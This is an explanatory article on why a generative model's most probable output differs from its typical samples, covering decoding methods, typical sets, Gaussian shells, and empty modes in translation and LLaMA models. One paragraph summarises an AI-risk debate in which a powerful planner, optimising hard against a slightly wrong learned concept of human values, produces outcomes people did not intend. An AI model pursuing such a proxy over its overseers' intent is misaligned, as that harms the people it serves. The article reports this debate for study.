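# Most Probable Outputs and Typical Samples of Generative Models

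## What do "most probable" and "typical" mean for a generative model?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new texts, images or other objects after training on a large collection of existing ones. It learns a probability distribution, which gives some outputs a higher probability than others. One way to get an output is to draw at random, so that each output appears in proportion to its probability. Another is to look for the output with the highest probability. The two methods often produce quite different kinds of output.

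*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compares a search for a highly probable continuation with random sampling, using GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released that year. The prompt was the opening of a news story about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The search produced text that began as a report on a published study, then repeated the name of a Mexican university again and again. A random sample from the same opening was a rambling story about "Bolivian Cavalleros" who live in a remote desert and say "Lunch, marge." Both texts are poor, the sample because it is too strange and the search result because it is too predictable. GPT-2 is a weak model by present standards, and Hewitt writes in *Generation Algorithms*, a set of Columbia University lecture notes, that plain random sampling keeps improving as models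 get stronger and their training data gets cleaner.

### How a language model gives a text a probability

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary usually has between ten thousand and a hundred thousand entries, according to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities:

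$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

One special token marks the end of the text, and its probability goes into the product like any other.

If a model gives the two words and end marker of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, each given what came before, the whole text has probability 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64. Real texts have hundreds of factors, and their products are very small, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In base 2, the example becomes −1 − 2 − 3 = −6. The probability that a model assigns to an output is called the output's likelihood, and people usually report it as a logarithm. The negative of that logarithm is the surprisal, here 6 bits, which means the text is as improbable as six heads in a row from a fair coin.

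Training adjusts the model until the texts in its training collection have a high likelihood. As Aboulalaâ points out, no term in the training objective refers to the world, so a high likelihood does not make a statement true. A text with a low likelihood is still possible, since even an ungrammatical sentence gets a small probability rather than zero.

Entropy is the average surprisal of random draws from a distribution:

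$$H=-\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its flips are easier to predict. In information theory, an output is typical if its surprisal is close to the entropy, meaning it is about as surprising as an average draw from that distribution. This differs slightly from the everyday sense of "typical" as average or very common. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) notes that random draws are overwhelmingly from these outputs, called the typical set, rather than the single most probable sequence.

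### From probabilities to an output

The model supplies only probabilities. A separate procedure, called decoding, turns them into text, and the person running the model chooses that procedure. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) objects to calling language models inherently random because the same model can often run with either a random or a deterministic procedure.

A sample is an output drawn at random from the model's distribution. Aboulalaâ compares drawing a single token to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, which is divided into one piece per token, each as long as its token's probability. The dart lands at a random point, and the token whose piece it hits is added to the text. The probabilities are then recomputed with that token in place, and the process repeats until the dart hits the end marker. Although each throw selects only the next token, the finished text is an exact draw from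 the distribution over whole texts, because a text's probability is exactly the product of the probabilities at each step. If the most probable word in a certain context occurs there 45% of the time, sampling from an accurate model produces it 45% of the time, whereas always picking the most probable word would produce it every time.

The mode is the single output with the highest probability:

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_x P(x)$$

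("Arg max" means "the x for which the following quantity is largest".) The most probable output may have little to do with what a model's samples look like. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives an example from a Chinese-to-English translation model. An exhaustive search for the most probable translation of a headline about a bombing in a Thai tourist area returned an empty output, with a log-probability of −7.91. The most probable translation of exactly twelve tokens, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people," had −9.60. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the model would return the empty translation about once in 2,700 samples and this particular sentence about once in 15,000. Someone who sampled from the model would therefore almost never see its most probable output, because nearly all of the probability lies on non-empty texts.

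The mode is hard to find because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^94 different strings of twenty tokens. Exact search is sometimes possible, but only because adding a token never raises a text's probability, so the search can abandon any beginning that is already less probable than the best complete text found so far. People usually use approximate methods that need less computation.

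Greedy decoding, the option that needs the least computation, picks the most probable next token at each step, but the resulting text may not be the most probable one. Suppose a two-token text can begin with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). The most probable second token has a probability of 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It misses the more probable text that starts with B, which has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

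Beam search partly corrects this shortsightedness. At each step it keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts, extends each by every possible token, and again keeps only the most probable. A beam of two would have kept both A and B in the example and found the more probable text. Beam search can still miss the mode if the mode has an improbable beginning that drops out of the beam early. The looping university name in the unicorn story came from a beam of 32. When Holtzman and colleagues widened the beam to 64 or more, GPT-2 tended to stop right after the opening.

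Between pure sampling and greedy decoding lies a dial, the temperature. Before it has probabilities, a language model computes a score for each token, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns the logits z into probabilities, and the temperature T enters as a divisor:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At T = 1, these are the model's own probabilities. As a small example, suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0.

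| Next token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| rug | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| roof | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |
| Entropy in bits | | 0.64 | 1.20 | 1.47 |

Halving the temperature makes "roof" nearly six times rarer, and doubling it makes "roof" about twice as common, but the ranking of the tokens never changes. As T approaches 0, all the probability moves to "sofa" and sampling becomes greedy decoding. As T grows without limit, the probability of each of the three tokens approaches one third. Raising each of the model's own probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the same table, and Hewitt writes the formula this way. A low temperature cannot remove a token altogether. In a vocabulary of fifty thousand tokens, very many bad ones each keep a small probability. Aboulalaâ reports that practitioners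 therefore nearly always combine temperature with truncation, which discards improbable tokens before the draw.

### Images and probability density

An image is stored as a list of numbers, one for the strength of each colour at each pixel. A colour picture 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 196,608 of them. Most image models treat these numbers as continuous, so the probability of any one exact image is zero, just as the probability that someone is exactly 175 centimetres tall, to every decimal place, is zero. Images can still be compared by their probability density, which is roughly the probability of landing in a tiny region around the image, divided by the size of that region. A density is not a probability and can be far greater than 1. The mode of an image model is the image with the highest density, and "likelihood", for images, means this density.

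A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a list of random numbers, usually from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, into an image in one pass. The discriminator receives a mixture of real training images and generated ones and estimates which are real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator at telling them apart and improving the generator at producing images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, the generator alone can make new images from new random numbers. Sampling is therefore easy, but an ordinary GAN gives no probability density for the images it makes. The most probable Gaussian input, a list of zeros, does not necessarily produce the most probable image, because the generator stretches some regions of its input and squeezes others, which changes the density.

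A diffusion model starts from the opposite process, the gradual ruin of an image. In the notation of Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, the training image x₀ becomes, at time t,

$$x_t=\alpha_t x_0+\sigma_t\varepsilon$$

where ε is Gaussian noise, and the share of the image falls while the share of the noise rises until practically nothing but noise is left. From many such ruined images a neural network learns the score, which is the direction in which one would have to change a noisy image to raise its density fastest. To make a new image, the model begins with pure noise and runs the process backwards in small steps. Each step uses the score to take away a little noise, and in the common random version it also adds a little new noise.

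Diffusion sampling follows the slopes given by the score, but it doesn't climb to the mode, because its steps balance the pull of the score against the noise. If the score is accurate, the finished images are samples, spread out as the training distribution is. Reaching images of unusually high density requires a deliberate change to the procedure. Karczewski and colleagues made such a change, using the fact that a diffusion model, unlike a GAN, lets one estimate an image's density from the changes along the path from noise to picture. From the same half-noisy image, ordinary sampling produced a normal picture and their density-seeking version produced something like a cartoon drawing, although the training data contained no cartoons.

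### The most probable member and the surest member

A phrase like "the most face-like image" can mean two things. It may mean the image with the highest density among images of faces, which is the mode of the class, argmax p(x|c), where x is the image and c the class. Or it may mean the image that a classifier is surest shows a face, argmax p(c|x). Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid c)\,p(c)}{p(x)}$$

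Since p(c) is the same for every image, the image x to which the classifier gives the highest probability of class c is the one with the largest ratio of p(x|c) to p(x). That image can be rare even within the class, as long as it is much rarer in general.

The most probable height for a man is different from the height that a classifier would most confidently label as a man's. Suppose, with invented figures, that a population is half men and half women, that men's heights follow a bell curve around 178 centimetres and women's around 165, and that both curves have a standard deviation of 7. The most probable height for a man is 178. A classifier that uses only height gives a person of 178 centimetres an 85% chance of being a man. At 200 centimetres it gives 99.95%, although men of that height are about 140 times rarer than men of 178. At three metres, taller than any man who has ever lived,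 the probability is higher still. It keeps rising with height, so a search for the height that maximises it has no natural stopping point.

One can also combine the two terms. Yoshida and colleagues searched for probable texts with a chosen property, such as a given length. They ranked partial texts by the model's log-probability plus the logarithm of a classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished text would have the property. By Bayes' rule, this sum is, up to a constant, the log-probability of the partial text given the property. The first term favors texts that are probable under the model, and the second steers the search toward the property. Guidance, a related technique for image models, gives the second term extra weight.

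The distinction matters in arguments about AI risk. A common worry is that an AI system pursuing a slightly wrong version of human values would bring about a worthless future. Grace (2022) answered in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that machine learning picks up complicated concepts well (face generators almost never leave out the nose), so a system that learned human values equally well might come close enough. Critics replied that a face generator only draws samples, whereas a powerful planner would search for whatever scores highest on its learned concept, and the highest-scoring "face" may not look human.

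## Why is the most probable item unlike almost every sample?

A model with exactly the right probabilities would still have a mode that looks unlike its samples, so bad training isn't needed to explain the difference. Sequences of biased coin flips show the same difference.

### A coin that favours heads

Suppose someone tosses a coin 16 times, and each toss has a 3/4 chance of landing heads. Heads is more likely than tails on every toss, so the most probable sequence is 16 heads, with a probability of (3/4)^16, or about 1%. Swapping one head for a tail divides a sequence's probability by three, so any particular sequence with 12 heads and 4 tails is 81 times less probable than all heads. But there are 1,820 such sequences and only one with all heads, so the most probable number of heads is 12, at 22.5%.

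| Heads | Probability of one such sequence | Surprisal of one such sequence | Number of such sequences | Probability of this many heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.0% | 6.6 bits | 1 | 1.0% |
| 14 | 0.11% | 9.8 bits | 120 | 13.4% |
| 12 | 0.012% | 13.0 bits | 1,820 | 22.5% |
| 10 | 0.0014% | 16.2 bits | 8,008 | 11.0% |
| 8 | 0.00015% | 19.3 bits | 12,870 | 2.0% |

Heads has a surprisal of 0.415 bits and tails has 2 bits, so the entropy of one toss is 3/4 × 0.415 + 1/4 × 2 = 0.811 bits. For 16 tosses the entropy is 13.0 bits, which is exactly the surprisal of a sequence with 12 heads. A sequence of all heads has only about half this average surprisal, although at this length it still turns up once in a hundred tries.

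At 1,000 tosses, the all-heads sequence has a probability of about 10^-125, so it effectively never turns up. A particular sequence with 750 heads is far less probable, at about 10^-244, but there are roughly 2^811 (about 10^244) sequences with close to 750 heads, and together they account for nearly all of the probability. The number of heads usually falls within about 14 of 750, which is one standard deviation. All heads is 18 standard deviations from the average, compared with 2.3 for 16 tosses, because the distance grows in proportion to the number of tosses while the standard deviation grows only with the square root.

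*The Source Coding Theorem*, a textbook chapter (MacKay, 2003), shows fifteen random strings of 100 digits, where each digit is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The entropy of the distribution over strings is 46.9 bits. The samples contain between 7 and 16 ones, and their surprisals range from 37.3 to 65.9 bits. The most probable string, 100 zeros, has a surprisal of 15.2 bits, far below that of any sample.

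### The typical set

For N independent draws from a distribution with an entropy of H bits per draw, the typical set contains every sequence whose surprisal per draw is within some tolerance ε of H:

$$T_\varepsilon^{(N)}=\left\{(x_1,\dots,x_N):\ \left|-\frac{1}{N}\log_2 P(x_1,\dots,x_N)-H\right|<\varepsilon\right\}$$

The asymptotic equipartition property is the theorem that the probability of drawing a member of this set approaches 1 as N grows, however small the tolerance. Shannon stated it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the paper that founded information theory.

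For independent draws the proof is short. It starts from the surprisal per draw, written as a sum:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\log_2 P(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(-\log_2 p(x_i)\bigr)$$

The right-hand side is the average of the surprisals of N independent draws, each with expected value H. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches H as N grows, which is the claim. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of landing outside the set by σ²/(Nε²), where σ² is the variance of one draw's surprisal (0.47 for this coin).

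With a tolerance of 0.1 bits per toss, the typical set for 16 tosses contains the sequences with 11, 12 or 13 heads, and 61% of samples fall in it. For 1,000 tosses, it covers 687 to 813 heads. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at least 95% of samples fall in that range, and the true figure is above 99.99%. The all-heads sequence is outside the typical set at any length, because its surprisal is always 0.415 bits per toss, which is 0.396 bits below the entropy.

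The definition also limits how many members the set can have. Each has a probability of at least 2^(-N(H+ε)), and the total cannot exceed 1, so there are at most 2^(N(H+ε)) of them. Each also has a probability of at most 2^(-N(H−ε)), and the total is close to 1, so there are at least nearly 2^(N(H−ε)). Shannon concluded that for most purposes one can act as though there were just 2^(HN) long sequences, each with probability 2^(-HN). For 1,000 tosses, 2^(HN) is about one in 10^57 of all possible sequences.

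Typical sequences can differ greatly in probability, and MacKay warns against taking "equipartition" to mean that they are all equally probable. In 1,000 tosses, 736 heads and 764 heads are both ordinary results, yet a given sequence with 764 heads is 3^28, or about 23 trillion, times as probable as one with 736. The two sequences are close only in their surprisals per toss, which differ by 0.04 bits.

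Leaving the mode out of the typical set is also partly a convention. To build the smallest collection holding 99% of the probability, one would start with all heads and add sequences in decreasing order of probability. Shannon showed that the size of this collection also grows like 2^(HN). All heads would contribute 10^-125 of the probability.

### When each draw depends on the earlier ones

Words in a text are not independent draws, so the proof above doesn't apply to them directly. Shannon extended the result to ergodic sources, in which any one long output has the same statistics as the whole collection of possible outputs. A source fails this condition if, for example, someone secretly picks either a fair coin or the 3/4 coin and uses it for all 1,000 tosses. The surprisal per toss will settle near 1 bit or near 0.811 bits, depending on the coin, and never near the source's entropy per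 toss, which is the average of the two.

The usual theorem for dependent sequences also requires the source to be stationary, meaning that the probabilities for the next symbol depend on what came before and not on the position in the text. The entropy rate, the limit of the entropy per symbol as sequences get longer, then replaces H. Language models don't fit these conditions well. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Locally Typical Sampling* that an end marker alone breaks ergodicity, since no other word can follow it. They avoid this problem by treating a language model as a process that keeps generating after the marker.

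Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, drop both conditions by comparing the text with something else. Before each draw, the model has a full distribution over the next token, and one can compute that distribution's entropy, Hₙ. The surprisal of the token that comes up may be higher or lower than Hₙ, but its expected value, given the text so far, is exactly Hₙ. The differences therefore tend to cancel over a long text, provided that no token the model can draw has a probability below some fixed floor:

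$$-\frac{1}{N}\log_2 P(x_1,\dots,x_N)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}H_n\ \longrightarrow\ 0$$

They checked this on texts from GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, drawing each token from the 100 most probable. The surprisal per token stayed within two standard deviations of the average entropy in every text they plotted. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found the same convergence in a chat version of Llama 3, where most of the scatter disappeared within the first ten tokens.

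In this version of the theorem, there is no longer a single H for all texts, because each text has its own average of the entropies along its path. A text stuck in a loop has very predictable next tokens, so both its entropies and its surprisals are low, and it can count as typical. The argument that ruled out all heads doesn't carry over either, because the coin's entropy is 0.811 bits whatever has come up so far, whereas a language model's most probable text may pass through contexts where one next token has nearly all the probability. One therefore has to measure how far that text is from ordinary samples.

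### The shell of a Gaussian

In a continuous distribution, a region of lower density can contain most samples because its volume is much larger, just as less probable coin sequences can make up most samples because there are many more of them. Suppose 100 independent numbers from a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) are the coordinates of a point in 100-dimensional space. The density at distance r from the centre is proportional to e^(-r²/2), so it is highest at the centre, where all the numbers are zero. The density there is e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, times as high as at radius 10. Yet about 84% of samples lie between radius 9 and radius 11, and more than 99% between 8 and 12.

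Very little volume lies near the centre. The circumference of a circle grows in proportion to r, the surface of an ordinary sphere in proportion to r², and the volume of a thin shell in 100 dimensions in proportion to r^99. Moving from radius 1 to radius 10 multiplies the shell's volume by 10^99 but divides the density by only about 3 × 10^21. The probability that a sample lies at radius r is proportional to volume times density, r^99 × e^(-r²/2), which peaks at a radius of 9.95. Only about 2 in 10^80 samples lie within radius 1 of the mode, compared with 68% in one dimension, where a shell's volume does not grow with r.

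The law of large numbers also locates the shell. The squared distance from the centre is a sum of 100 squared numbers, each with an average of 1, so it is usually near 100 and the distance is near 10. A point's surprisal is a constant plus r²/2 (in natural units), where r is its distance from the centre, so a point with a typical radius also has a typical surprisal. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, derive the typical set of a Gaussian in d dimensions this way and get a shell around radius √d. They illustrate this with a Gaussian over images centred on a uniformly grey picture. The grey picture has the highest density, but the samples are full of noise and none looks like it. A colour picture 256 pixels wide and high has 196,608 numbers, so the shell would have a radius of 443 standard deviations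 and a thickness of only about one or two.

### When the mode is typical after all

The mode is typical if the distribution is uniform. Every sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses has a surprisal of exactly 1,000 bits, so all heads is tied for most probable and is as typical as any other sequence.

The most probable item is also typical if the distribution over whole outputs is close to certain. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) allows only this exception, an "extremely low entropy" distribution. Near-certainty at each step isn't enough if the output is long. A coin that lands heads 999 times in 1,000 gives all heads in 98.4% of 16-toss runs, but in only about one in 22,000 runs of 10,000 tosses.

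Memorised books are a real example. When Mudireddy and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a passage from *Alice in Wonderland*, the model's entropy averaged only 0.11 bits per token, which they take to mean that it gave each next token a probability of about 99%. The passage's surprisal was several standard deviations below even that low entropy, so the model gave the passage a higher probability than it would give its own samples. Yet the researchers expect a random draw to depart from the book after about 100 tokens.

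Short answers from a chat model may vary so little that the most probable one may well be an answer users often see. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which is the number of equally probable next tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's actual distribution. The training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant cut this number by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of the answer. At a branching factor of 12, ten tokens allow about 62 billion equally probable texts, compared with about six at 1.2. Five hundred tokens at 1.2 would still allow about 10^40, though the branching factor often falls further as a text goes on.

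### What typicality leaves out

Whether an output is typical depends only on its probability. If a coin lands heads with probability 3/4, a run of 750 heads followed by 250 tails has a surprisal exactly equal to the entropy of 1,000 flips. It therefore belongs to the typical set, even though people who saw it would suspect that it wasn't random.

Nalisnick and colleagues ran into this problem when they used typicality to detect images unlike a model's training data. High density alone was a poor guide, because a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers, which it never generates. Their test averages the surprisal of a batch of images and flags the batch if the result is too far above or below the model's entropy. With that model, it flagged every batch of ten house-number pictures. But a model trained on celebrity faces gave the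 animal and vehicle photographs almost the same spread of likelihoods as faces, and their average surprisal was even closer to the model's entropy than that of new faces. With a model trained on pictures of clothing, the test flagged about 1% of batches of 25 pictures of letters and about 5% of batches of actual clothing, and no choice of tolerance would have fixed this.

The theorem is also about long sequences of independent draws. A single picture isn't such a sequence, because neighbouring pixels depend heavily on each other. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues that applying typicality properly requires first turning the data into an independent sequence, which may be too difficult with limited samples and an imperfect model.

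For text, typical means typical of the model, which may differ from what is typical of human writing. Meister and colleagues note that plain sampling from a language model without an end marker already draws from its typical set, yet isn't known for producing good text. They attribute this to differences between the model's distribution and human language, and propose a stricter condition on each word instead. Mudireddy and colleagues found that their very long samples counted as typical, though they were often ungrammatical and repetitive. They also found that an article from *Harper's Magazine* was several standard deviations too surprising to be a likely sample from Llama 3.1 8B.

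## What is the single most probable text, and why is it so often empty?

When researchers have searched exhaustively for a language model's most probable text, they have often found an empty one, with the end marker as its first token. Ordinary decoding methods, such as greedy decoding and beam search with a small beam, rarely return an empty text, so this is easy to miss when using them.

### How an exact search works

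*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes an exact search for machine translation. The search relies on the fact that adding a token never makes a text more probable.

The search starts with an ordinary beam search and uses the log-probability of the result as a bound. It then explores possible texts depth-first, adding one token at a time and backing up to the last untried option whenever a branch ends. It abandons any partial text whose log-probability falls below the bound. When it finds a complete text above the bound, that text's log-probability becomes the new bound. It tries the end marker first at each step, so the empty translation is the first complete text it scores. Once no branches remain, the best complete text found is the mode.

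A fairly probable empty text makes this search much easier. Two different partial texts of the same length can't both be the start of one output, so the probabilities of all partial texts of that length add up to at most 1. The empty translation of the Thai headline had a probability of about 1 in 2,700, so fewer than 2,700 partial translations of any given length can be more probable than the empty one, however large the vocabulary. About half of the translation searches in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) finished within 1,000 runs of the model, though a few needed 100,000 or more.

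The search isn't guaranteed to be this quick. Pachet and Roy (2026) prove in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that finding the mode is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into an artificial language model. The model writes m random true-or-false values, each with probability 1/2. It stops if the values solve the puzzle, and otherwise writes one more token, chosen at random from two. A text that solves the puzzle has probability 2^-m and any other text has half that, so finding the mode would solve the puzzle. The problem is still NP-hard if the length of the text is fixed in advance.

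### What the searches found

Stahlberg and Byrne searched for the most probable German translations of 2,169 English sentences. The most probable translation, or mode, was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, including almost all of those longer than 40 tokens. Beam search with a beam of 10 scored 30.3 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a human translation. Exact search, which always finds the mode, scored 2.1. Beam search did well partly because it missed the mode for 57.7% of the sentences. With a beam of 100, it still missed the mode for 53.6%.

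Yoshida and colleagues extended the search to a wider range of models. The largest was LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of it trained further on instructions and full answers.

| Model | Task | Inputs | Empty modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stahlberg and Byrne's base model | English to German | 2,169 | 51.8% |
| Their larger, highly tuned model | English to German | 2,169 | 25.8% |
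| MarianMT | Chinese to English | 2,002 | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on stories | Last sentence of a story | 1,571 | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | Following instructions | 1,000 | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | Following instructions | 1,000 | 16% |
| Guanaco | Following instructions | 1,000 | 7.7% |

Even so, the geometric mean probability of an empty answer across the prompts was only about 1 in 9,000 for LLaMA-7B and 1 in 400,000 for Guanaco.

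The only obvious defect in the modes of the translation and story models was emptiness, but the modes of the LLaMA-family models had other defects. For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output". Guanaco's mode was often a fragment of the prompt, such as "guitar" for a question about how to learn the guitar. LLaMA's mode often repeated the whole prompt, in one case a message telling children to keep the cats away from a new puppy.

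Many of the other modes were sensible short answers, especially to factual questions. For example, LLaMA's mode for the name of Google's email service was "Gmail". A sensible mode can still be wrong. For a question about the first British instrumental to top the US charts, Alpaca's and Guanaco's modes both named "Apache" by The Shadows, but the reference answer was "Telstar" by The Tornados.

No one appears to have published rates of empty modes for current models. The nearest recent work uses approximations or a different kind of search. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested Qwen and Olmo models using beam search with up to three beams and by picking the most probable of up to 32 samples. Thirty-two samples would almost never include an empty answer that occurs once in 9,000. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) uses a depth-first search to look for every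 answer above a fixed probability on ARC puzzles, which ask for a grid of coloured squares. Each puzzle has a definite solution, so we could infer little from the results about open-ended questions.

### The most probable text of a given length

When the mode is empty, one can search instead for the most probable text of a fixed length. This search takes longer because that text is usually less probable than the overall mode, so fewer branches fall below the bound. Yoshida and colleagues therefore stopped at 12 tokens.

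One of the stories was about a girl named Sarah who gets a telescope and looks at the night sky every evening. The most probable ending overall was empty, with a log-probability of −7.79. The most probable six-token ending was "Sarah never looked back," at −7.97, so the empty ending was only about 1.2 times as probable. The most probable seven-token ending was "Sarah loved her new telescope," which is exactly what the human author wrote. In ten randomly selected stories, the most probable endings of 8, 10 and 12 tokens were all grammatical and relevant.

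The translations were usually fluent too, provided that the length left room for the whole sentence, but there were exceptions among the long sentences. For a sentence about Tata Steel possibly selling a factory, the best ten-token translation was "Chargé d'affaires a.i.", an unrelated diplomatic title. Fixing the length had ruled out the empty text, but in this case a stock phrase replaced it.

Requiring a minimum length works less well than requiring an exact one. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many were still far too short. When they required them to be as long as the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU, compared with 37.0 for beam search with a beam of 10. They could finish this exact search on only about half of the test set. At the right length, the mode was at least as good as the beam search output, so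 the main problem was the model's bias toward short texts.

### Errors of the model

Empty examples in the training data don't fully explain why translation models favor empty outputs. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) removed every English-German sentence pair with an empty side before training. Beam search with a beam size of 512 still returned an empty translation for 52.5% of 200 German test sentences. They found two causes.

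The first is label smoothing, a technique that keeps a model from becoming overconfident. Training normally pushes the probability of the correct next token toward 1. With label smoothing, the target is 0.9, and the other tokens share the remaining 0.1. Smoothing lowered the average log-probability per token of the human translations from −0.40 to −0.51. For a translation of 20 tokens, the total falls from −8.0 to −10.2. The log-probability of the empty translation averaged −8.94 without smoothing and −9.41 with it, so smoothing makes the empty translation more probable than a 20-token human translation.

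*Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) also found that label smoothing usually increases how often the empty text outranks the beam search output. Models that can give a token a probability of exactly zero had the problem less often. But smoothing can't be the only cause, since 43% of the German sentences in Shi and colleagues' test still had empty translations without it.

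The second cause is that sentences of every length end with the same marker. The model has to give this marker a probability near one at the right position and near zero everywhere else. If the right length is hard to predict, the model gives the marker some probability at positions where it never occurred in training, including the very first. Shi and colleagues gave each sentence length its own marker and exempted these markers from smoothing. The share of empty translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%, and the average probability of an empty translation fell from about 1 in 12,000 to about 1 in 20 trillion. However, the translations that the wide beam found were still about a quarter shorter than the human ones.

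This is good evidence that model error can produce empty modes, because a model that perfectly fit training data without empty translations would give the empty translation a probability of zero.

### The mode's share of the probability

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) object to judging a model by its mode. They argue that the mode usually has a negligible share of the total probability, so a bad mode reveals little about what the model has learned. They call the mode's failure to represent good translations the "inadequacy of the mode".

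Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models that translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. On sentences like those in training, between 7% and 29% of inputs, depending on the language pair, produced at least one empty sample. Those inputs averaged only 1.2 empty samples in 1,000. The samples resembled human translations fairly well in length, vocabulary and word order, while beam search outputs were usually too short. On harder test sentences in one language pair, all 1,000 samples were different for 87% of the inputs. Because the probability is spread over so many translations, Eikema and Aziz consider the most probable one essentially arbitrary. They recommend methods that use many samples, such as minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate most similar to the other samples.

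The argument explains how a model with an empty mode can produce mostly reasonable samples. It doesn't explain why the mode is empty, since the best endings of Sarah's story also had tiny probabilities but were good sentences. It also doesn't imply that a single random sample will be a good translation. For English news translated into German, single samples scored 20.5 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to human translations, compared with 34.9 for beam search.

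Aboulalaâ gives a different reason to avoid the mode, which is that a maximally predictable text carries almost no information. This is a fair criticism of an empty answer, but the answer "Gmail" is predictable to the model and still useful to someone who doesn't know the name.

Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar found that the mode has a large share of the probability in grammar correction. They trained the same kind of network to translate and to correct grammar. On average, the grammar model gave 40% of the probability to a single correction. Beams wider than ten always found its mode, and widening the beam did no harm, whereas translation quality fell sharply with very wide beams. They attribute the difference to how many acceptable outputs each task has, since two people who correct the same sentence usually write nearly the same thing and two translators often don't.

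### Contaminated data

Yoshida and colleagues argue that the number of acceptable outputs matters because it determines how easily a rare mistake in the data can become the mode. Suppose that an input has N good answers, all equally common. In a fraction ε of the training examples, one of M bad answers appears instead, and these are equally common too. A model that learns these frequencies perfectly gives each good answer a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad answer a probability of ε/M. The bad answers are more probable if

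$$\frac{\varepsilon}{M}>\frac{1-\varepsilon}{N}$$

Multiplying both sides by MN gives εN > M − εM, and therefore

$$\varepsilon>\frac{M}{N+M}$$

| Good answers | Bad answers | Noise above which a bad answer is the mode |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1/3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 2^100 | 10 | about 7.9 × 10^-30 |

The first and last rows are Yoshida and colleagues' examples. A simple sentence might have 20 good translations, so a third of the data would have to be bad before the mode was bad. A scientific paper might have 2^100 good abstracts. If one training example in a trillion contained one of the ten bad abstracts, each bad abstract would be about 10^17 times as probable as any particular good one. Sampling from the model would still produce a bad abstract only about once in a trillion tries.

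The mode is bad when a single bad answer is more common than the most common good one, whether or not the good answers are equally common. This requires repetitive noise, because mistakes that are all different each get a tiny probability and so harm samples rather than the mode. Yoshida and colleagues call the repetitive kind "low-entropy distractors". An empty answer is one example, since there is only one way to write nothing. Copying the input is another, since each input has only one exact copy. They cite a 2018 experiment by Ott and colleagues in which adding copied sentences to the training data of translation models worsened the results of searches for probable translations.

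### Longer texts and more empty modes

If the contamination argument is right, empty modes should be more common for longer texts, because longer texts can be written in more ways. The searches found this in translation, where empty modes were more common for longer source sentences, and in LLaMA and its variants, where they were more common when the reference answer was longer. Open-ended prompts also tended to have empty modes more often than factual questions with one answer. The stories showed no clear pattern, probably because their endings were all about the same length.

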